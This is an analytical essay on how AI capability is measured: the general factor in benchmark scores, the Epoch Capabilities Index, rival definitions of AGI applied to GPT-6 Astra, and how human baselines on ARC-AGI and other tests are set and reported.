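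Suppose that ten labs each have a separate team for every benchmark, and that no team's work helps any other team. Richer labs hire better teams and buy more computing power, so their models score higher on every benchmark. The scores would show a very strong general factor even though no model had any general ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two possibilities. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case.

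The essay offers a little evidence for the contingent view. In Epoch AI's data, the second-largest component, after the general one, separated out models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the second component was only borderline significant.

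There is also evidence for the deep view. Early LLMs were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. That would be very surprising if every ability needed separate work. Today's abilities probably come from both a lot of shared learning from text and a lot of separate work on the skills that customers pay for.

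### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A strong general factor lets one number summarise many scores, even if nobody knows what causes the factor. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

The index combines scores using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A simple average would not work, because few models are tested on the same benchmarks and an easy benchmark would count as much as a hard one. If one model was tested only on an old benchmark and another only on a new one, they can still be compared through a third model tested on both, because its two scores indicate how much harder the new benchmark is.

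The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at the same time. The expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 88%. With a steeper slope, scores would rise from near zero to near 100% over a smaller range of capability.

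Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It has no maximum.

Two models with the same value on the index can be good at different things. In the Claudiness essay, the general component accounted for only about half the variance in the scores behind the index. (The gap between this and the 75% for Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks is smaller than it looks, because the share tends to fall as benchmarks are added. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance with four benchmarks and 51% with forty.) Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

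The distances between values are harder to interpret than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the formula. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same benchmark scores about as well and rank the models in the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others. So the index is more useful for ranking models, or predicting their scores, than for measuring how much more capable one is than another. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

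### Achievement or intelligence?

Ilić and Gignac avoided the word "intelligence" and called their factor "artificial general ability". They wrote that it is unclear whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, although Krakauer credits them with concluding that it measures achievement. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) come closer to that conclusion in *Defining Intelligence*, as they think the evidence favours achievement.

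Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the capacity to solve *novel* problems. An LLM may have been trained on thousands of problems like the ones in a benchmark, or even the same ones. In that case, its score is more like a school exam result, which depends heavily on what the pupil has studied.

This distinction matters less for people than for models. Vocabulary tests measure knowledge, but they are also good measures of g, probably because people who grow up in the same society hear many of the same words and faster learners remember more of them. Models are trained on vastly different amounts of text, and developers can add more on any subject, so one model may know more than another simply because it was trained on more text.

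In 2011, after IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued a challenge in which computers would take a new set of IQ tests written by experts. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information for itself, and Detterman would count only success at this level as true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that LLMs partly meet the second challenge, because developers know they should not train on benchmark questions. They add that LLMs often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases and make errors that people easily avoid.

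Researchers could make progress by finding a test unlike anything developers train for and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. The Claudiness essay proposes this but notes that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model chooses the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid going back to empty ones. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the models had a general ability.

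The picture version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. GPT-5 got 28% of these puzzles right, while Qwen3-VL-235B, a model with much less of a reputation, got 49%. Guessing would give 12.5%. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is little more than a hint that the factor doesn't extend to visual reasoning.

Gignac and Szodorai also propose redefining AGI as the shared variance in AI systems' performance rather than a level of ability, so it could exist among weak systems as well as strong ones. This makes AGI a closer parallel to g, but it has the odd consequence that the batch of toy robots with three trivial skills would have AGI, while a group of identical machines that could do any human job would not.

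Krakauer reasons similarly when he takes the weakening of the factor as a sign that AI is not moving towards AGI. But the models' average score rose by 21 percentage points over the same period. AGI is usually defined by how many tasks a machine can do, and by that definition the rise matters more than whether the models' strengths have become less alike.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

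Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. There is plenty of reason to ask whether AI benchmarks do. Kearns cites studies in which rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered models' scores, even though a change of names should not affect someone who can do arithmetic.

Kearns describes two conditions that a set of benchmarks should meet. Convergent validity means that if two benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Discriminant validity means that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, a history quiz. Otherwise the scores are evidence of some general ability to do well on benchmarks, and they don't show whether a model has mathematical ability in particular.

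Current benchmarks easily meet the first condition but only just meet the second. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Both figures may be somewhat inflated because, as Epoch AI notes elsewhere, models released years apart differ on almost any task. The general factor makes a single index possible, but it also makes claims about specific abilities harder to justify.

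Kearns tried to separate the specific abilities by controlling for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 language tasks gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, gave two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%, and a third that accounted for 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size.

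The results don't quite support this. The preferred model also rescaled the scores, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the preferred model. The rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. Percentages are no more natural than the rescaled scores, so whether models appear to have one large factor or two depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in CHC theory.

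Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should stop looking for a hidden ability. They distinguish generality, the aim of building systems that do well at many tasks, from the belief that a real property called intelligence explains why some systems do. They think evaluators need only generality. Evaluators can measure this directly by setting a wide range of tasks and reporting how well and how reliably a model performs as the tasks get harder.

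This avoids the dispute about what the factor is, but an evaluator can't test every task, and a summary of past scores may help predict the rest. Kearns tested this by setting aside each of 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weaker 80% of models to estimate how those abilities related to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. These predictions were more accurate than those based on model size alone on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56.

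All 19 tasks came from the same collection, however, so this is a bit like predicting one school exam from 18 others. In people, g also predicts performance in training and at work. Dhar and colleagues found that users of LMArena, where people compare models' answers, did not consistently prefer the models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence. Users may like an answer for its tone or layout, though, so their preferences aren't a very good measure of ability. A test closer to the studies of people would check whether the general factor predicts how well models do the jobs that companies give them.

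## How does the definition of intelligence change the verdict on an AI system?

A general factor ranks AI models against one another but sets no threshold for general intelligence, so whether any model is generally intelligent depends on the definition. People who announce that AGI has arrived don't always give one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that this was his second such declaration that year. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition or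 a test.

### Doing tasks or learning them

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a system must be able to do the tasks from the start or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include every possible task, every important one, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that this definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The target also moves, because work is worth less once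 machines do it cheaply, so the most valuable work will tend to be whatever machines still can't do. And because "systems" is plural, a thousand narrow programs that each excel at one job might together qualify.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI also judges systems by what they do, but it has several grades instead of one pass mark. It rates the range of tasks separately from how well a system does them. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. Below these is "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person.

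In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it had built in, how much experience it has had and how far the new task differs from earlier ones. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. They are equally good at the game, but the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition, unless its programmer had built in the strategy or had already trained it on a nearly identical game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

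Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They criticise definitions based on performing tasks because the list of tasks to test never ends, but SAI has much the same problem. To show that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task, someone has to test it on a great many tasks. They also leave "useful" undefined, as they acknowledge.

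They present SAI as a case for specialisation, arguing that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But a system that could learn either job would have a very general ability to learn, even if each trained copy did only one. An infant who could grow up to be either a surgeon or a plumber is general in the same way.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult's range of mental abilities and proficiency in each. They reject economic measures, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, because a product such as the iPhone can make billions without being intelligent.

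Imagine two machines. The fixed system does most paid work better than the people who now do it, but can't learn anything new. The learning system starts with no skills, but can acquire any skill a person can in about the same time. The definitions disagree about both machines, and about people:

| Definition | Fixed system | Learning system, before any teaching | One ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|---|
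| OpenAI's charter | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| DeepMind's levels | High level | Low level | Low level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails, because it can't store new memories | Fails | Probably falls a little short |
| ARC Prize | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| SAI | Fails | Fails, because it only equals people | Fails |

An ordinary adult fails the test in OpenAI's charter because no one person outperforms accountants at accounting, nurses at nursing, and so on through most of the economy. The human workforce could be said to have general intelligence in this sense, but no single person does. The premise that people have general intelligence is therefore false by the charter's standard, so anyone who starts from that premise can't use the charter to decide whether a machine has general intelligence too.

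Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly all the existing definitions. They call the one based on a well-educated adult inconsistent, because human abilities are not really general, and they call DeepMind's unachievable, because no system with finite resources could do so much directly. The first complaint is mostly about the name. "As able as a well-educated adult" could be a clear goal even if "general" is the wrong word for it. They reply that the misleading name has led people to aim too narrowly at imitating humans, which is a reasonable but separate concern. The second complaint seems too strong, because a wide range of tasks need not be infinite.

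### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors wanted a definition of AGI that anyone could check. They took ten broad abilities from CHC theory, the standard model of how human abilities are organised, and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A system that scores the full 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
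| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, which is typically tested by asking the model about something the user told it the day before. They also scored zero on avoiding hallucinations, meaning not making things up when retrieving what they know. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because much more capable models have appeared since, and Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, even on the project's website.

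The total scores depend on how the ten abilities are weighted. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage alone counted for 40 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 60, it would score 38%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

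It is less obvious that the categories suit a machine. Psychologists arrived at them by studying how people differ, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree won't appear in the theory, however important it is. For example, some models' scores on arithmetic problems change when researchers change only the names in them, but IQ tests have no category for coping with new names, because people who can do the arithmetic can do it whatever the names are. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions, but as a way to catch models that have trained on the test. A machine could get full marks on all ten abilities and still fail at something psychologists don't measure because people find it so easy.

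A test may also measure something different in a machine. The number of digits people can repeat is a fair guide to how much they can keep in mind while thinking, but a computer can store a million digits without thinking. Abilities that are separate in people may also not be separate in models. When Ilić and Gignac looked for four CHC abilities in LLMs, they found a general factor and only one narrower factor.

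Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are using CHC theory as a checklist, not as an account of how machines work. A model that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real gap, whatever the correlations are. This is a good defence of the ten separate scores, but a weaker one of treating 100% as AGI, because that requires a complete checklist. They say theirs is incomplete, and it leaves out bodily skills, for instance.

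The full score is also a high standard for a person, since it represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than most graduates could manage. One sample problem is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. Other tasks involve repeating a rhythm and spotting a musical mistake.

It is also hard to decide whether workarounds should count. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it very long documents to read each time, and for its hallucinations by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. But people often use one ability to make up for another. SF, the runner who learned to repeat 79 digits, did it by turning them into running times, and nobody would say he hadn't really remembered them. A better objection to long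 documents is that they are expensive and don't work well for tasks that take weeks.

### Does a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. This lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Low scores reduce the geometric mean much more. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Low scores have an even greater effect on the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

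| Scores out of 100 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| Ten abilities at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven system with a zero scores 30 points higher than the even one on the arithmetic mean but 60 points lower on the geometric mean. This reversal is fragile. Raising the weakest ability from 0 to 1, as in the middle row, would make hardly any practical difference, but it puts the uneven system ahead on the geometric mean too.

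Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this idea to criticise the AGI score. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a system's weakest part often limits the whole. The proposed measure combines a family of averages, each calculated by raising the scores to a power p, taking the mean, and then taking the pth root. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% in Fourati's calculations.

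Fourati cites GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, as evidence that 24% is the fairer figure, because they are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the designers of a benchmark decide how hard it is. GPT-5's scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to 58%.

The measure also depends heavily on an arbitrary number. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a value equal to a millionth of full marks. If the value were a hundredth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 39%, and its overall score from 24% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, so we can't tell from their scores which value is closer to the truth.

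Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new memories after brain surgery, would have scored close to zero for memory storage. An arithmetic mean would largely hide this severe loss of general learning ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

But Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, would have scored zero for both visual and auditory processing, which would have made her geometric mean zero. Yet she learned several languages, took a university degree and wrote books, so she clearly had general intelligence. People need memory to learn almost anything, whereas they can often learn through touch what others learn by eye or ear. Neither formula can reflect this difference, because both treat the ten abilities as interchangeable.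 How much a zero counts should depend on what people need the missing ability for.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed and found that none is generally accepted. Some of the tests are very old, and machines have already passed one of them, the Turing test. According to Scientific American, GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025 and received little news coverage. For this test, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of new results for Astra.

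Astra can't pass some other tests for reasons that have little to do with its intellect. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar kitchen to make a cup of coffee, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot body. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

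Astra's benchmark scores are impressive but uneven, and what they imply depends on the definition of intelligence. It got 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Very few people could come close to Astra in mathematics, but it would score no higher than GPT-5 on that part of Hendrycks and colleagues' system, because mathematics is worth only 10 points and GPT-5 already had all of them. The computer tasks matter more under OpenAI's charter, since far more people earn a living from office work than from research mathematics. But a score of 72.6% doesn't show whether Astra outperforms office workers, let alone whether it outperforms people at most valuable work.

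The case for Astra is strongest when intelligence is defined as learning efficiency. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and goals, and the real world is much more open-ended. This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, which covers *any* skill a human can acquire.

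The definition also has to specify what counts as one system. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society therefore does not credit Astra with all the abilities of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so under its definition the models' combined abilities arguably would count.

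Brockman relied on none of these tests and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept," in remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Under an agreement of October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have had to verify any such claim. By the time of Astra's launch, Brockman said, the contract no longer depended on AGI. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which is what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it.

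Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted the claim for a more concrete reason. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but whether such failures matter again depends on the definition. They would refute the claim if AGI means matching every human mental ability, but would be nearly irrelevant if it means outperforming people at most paid work.

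People sometimes complain that sceptics change the test of intelligence whenever a machine passes it. Doing so can be unfair, but it can also be a way of learning from a bad test. Chess seemed a reasonable test because people who play it well tend to be good at other difficult things. Then Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else, which showed that this connection doesn't hold for machines.

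### Can "human-level" be defined at all?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the problem is more basic than a poor choice of tests, because "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ enormously in ability, education and the tools they use, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining scores and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. A claim that a system is an AGI has to specify the tasks and how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar argues that without these details the claim is undefined rather than false.

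Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the pass mark is an average of 90%, and a system does every office task perfectly but can't do any nursing tasks. The system just passes if nursing makes up 10% of the tasks, and fails at 10.1%. Majumdar's result is correct, but something similar happens with any pass mark. A student who barely passes an exam might have failed if one question had been different, and this doesn't make the exam meaningless.

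A vague concept can also have clear cases. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with no hair is bald. If a machine did at least as well as the best person at every task, under the same conditions, its average would be at least as high as anyone's, whatever weights we gave the tasks and whether we used the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. We could then call the machine human-level or better without settling any of Majumdar's questions about weights. A pocket calculator is just as clearly below human level, because it beats people at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

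This answers the claim that "human-level" is meaningless, but it doesn't help much with Astra, which is far better than most people at some things and may be worse than a child at others. The verdict on such a system depends on how much weight each ability gets. Johnson does not accept that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no stable definition exists to judge it by, but without a definition nobody can show that it isn't an AGI either.

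## Which humans are AI systems compared with, and under what conditions?

Someone who says that an AI system has reached "human level" could be comparing it with a typical person, a well-educated adult, an expert, the best person alive, or all of humanity. These standards can differ greatly. Most people speak one or two languages and a few interpreters work in six or seven, while humanity speaks about 7,000. A program that translated well between a hundred languages would outperform any individual but still fall far short of humanity.

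No individual has the range of all humanity, and few people are even average at everything. Suppose that people vary in ten abilities, and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, as in the imaginary tests used earlier to illustrate g. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. With a hundred abilities, it is one in 101. Requiring a machine to match the median person at everything therefore sets a standard that hardly any person meets.

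### Average people and panels of people

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for seeing what difference the human standard makes, because the organisers tested hundreds of members of the public. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

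Two people tried the hidden tasks in the first version of the ARC benchmark and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people recruited over the internet and found an average score of 64.2% on a public set of tasks, although 790 of the 800 public tasks were solved by at least one person. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power. The comparison is rough because the task sets differed, but o3 did clearly better than the average recruit and worse than the two original testers.

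For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested 407 people in person. ARC Prize (2025) launched the test with two human scores, an average of 60% and a "panel" score of 100%. The panel score means that at least two people had solved every task. Other ways of counting give other figures:

| Human score on ARC-AGI-2 | Result |
|---|---|
| All questions people tried, including ones the organisers later dropped | 62% |
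| Questions in the final test, counting every attempt | 66% |
| Final test, averaging by task | 75% |
| The 120 tasks used to rank AI models | 53% or lower |
| Tasks solved by at least two people | 100% |

The first three figures come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The fourth is an estimate from a LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, based on a chart in which, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it.

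A panel can get full marks even if all its members do badly. If exactly two people out of ten solved each task, the panel would score 100% and the average member 20%. The LessWrong post points out that luck also lets some very hard tasks into the test. If ten people try a task that only one person in ten can solve, two or more of them will solve it about 26% of the time, and the organisers will then count it as solvable by people. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks.

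The human averages probably understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after ten seconds counted as failing it. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to abandon hard tasks and look for easier ones.

The LessWrong post reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about the same as the post's estimate for the average person, and that Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%. Gemini Deep Think's score was well above that estimate but still below the panel standard, which no individual is known to have met either.

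### Astra and the people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 people tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They were members of the public with varied jobs, not selected for any special skill. Each person had one attempt at a game, limited to 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the organisers considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it.

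The organisers describe ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, which again is true of the group but not of each person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games used to score AI models are harder than the public ones.

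A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is also more than a typical person would get. To score each level, the organisers take the median number of actions among people who completed it, divide that by the player's number, and square the result. Someone who takes twice as many actions as the median gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a person who matched the median on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

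ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The organisers think a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone, and they now report both scores.

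The higher score seems fairer to compare with people's scores, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Under the standard conditions, a person would have to play with something like Henry Molaison's amnesia, relying on written notes. Even so, 62.7% may well be above what the average participant would have scored, since most attempts at the easier public games failed.

In a run with the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with a better-than-average group. Before the launch, the organisers expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. They now accept that Astra has surpassed human parity by this measure.

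### Easy questions and consistent answers

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of 544 questions that, unlike research mathematics, are easy for people. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill.

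On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues did not apply this standard to people. Four people answered each original question once, and nobody answered the variants or repeated a question. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the single-try scores of the top 12 models. This figure slightly overstates human performance, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before they removed those questions, the human average was 80.3%.

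We can roughly estimate how consistent people would have been. Nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get the first one right, so if the variants are about as hard for people as the originals, the average person could score at most about 91%. If people's mistakes were random slips, equally likely on every question, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time (0.908^16). The true figure is probably between the two, because some questions and some people produce more mistakes than others. The best model is therefore probably more consistent than the average person on these questions, and several others may be too.

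Kelly and colleagues answer that the gap between the models' best and most consistent performance is just as large on the 86 families whose original question all four people solved. But one correct answer from each of four people doesn't show that any of them is consistent. If each person had a 95% chance of answering correctly, all four would be right 81% of the time, but one person would give 16 correct answers in a row only 44% of the time.

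The researchers also chose the questions to expose models' weaknesses. They kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models got it wrong at least once, while people's failures were a reason to throw a question out. This is a sensible way to find faults in models, but it makes the test a poor sample of what people find easy. People and models also tend to fail at different things. Before the final selection, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Three of the four people who had to list the capital letters in a sentence added or left out a letter.

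There can be good reasons to demand more consistency from a machine than from a person. A company may use one model for millions of tasks, and a single misread number can ruin a long piece of work. These reasons apply whether or not people are reliable, so they don't show that a machine that makes occasional mistakes is below human level.

### Human scores without their conditions

Kelly and colleagues described how they tested people, but many reports leave this out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave their screen resolution.

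The researchers then tested how much these details matter by giving people 960 picture questions from ten existing benchmarks, each with two possible answers, under different conditions. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, and learned the question only afterwards, got 67% right. People who read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked got 81% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first human score but only six beat the second.

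On one benchmark, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%. Kang and colleagues obtained a human score no higher than 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Their participants saw the pictures at a fixed size on an ordinary screen and could not zoom in, so many of the details may have been impossible to make out. The original participants may have had better conditions. Because scores can differ this much, a human score means little unless the testing conditions are reported with it.

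Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited viewing time, since this is closest to how researchers test the models. They also recommend letting people zoom in when a question depends on small details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model outperformed experts with reference materials or non-experts without them.

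### Performance and competence

A low score can understate ability even when the test conditions are recorded. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student can know the material and still fail. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should respect this distinction when they compare people with machines.

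The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a related mistake, which he called "anthropofabulation": judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of requiring near-perfect grammar from a language model before crediting it with human-like competence, while excusing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. Treating the ARC panel's 100% as one person's score would be a similar error.

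In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of being unfair to machines. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it, without checking whether something else caused the failure. For example, researchers can test a language model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is more grammatical, or by checking which sentence it treats as more probable. The second method often gives better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

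Unequal preparation can also skew comparisons between people and AI systems. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

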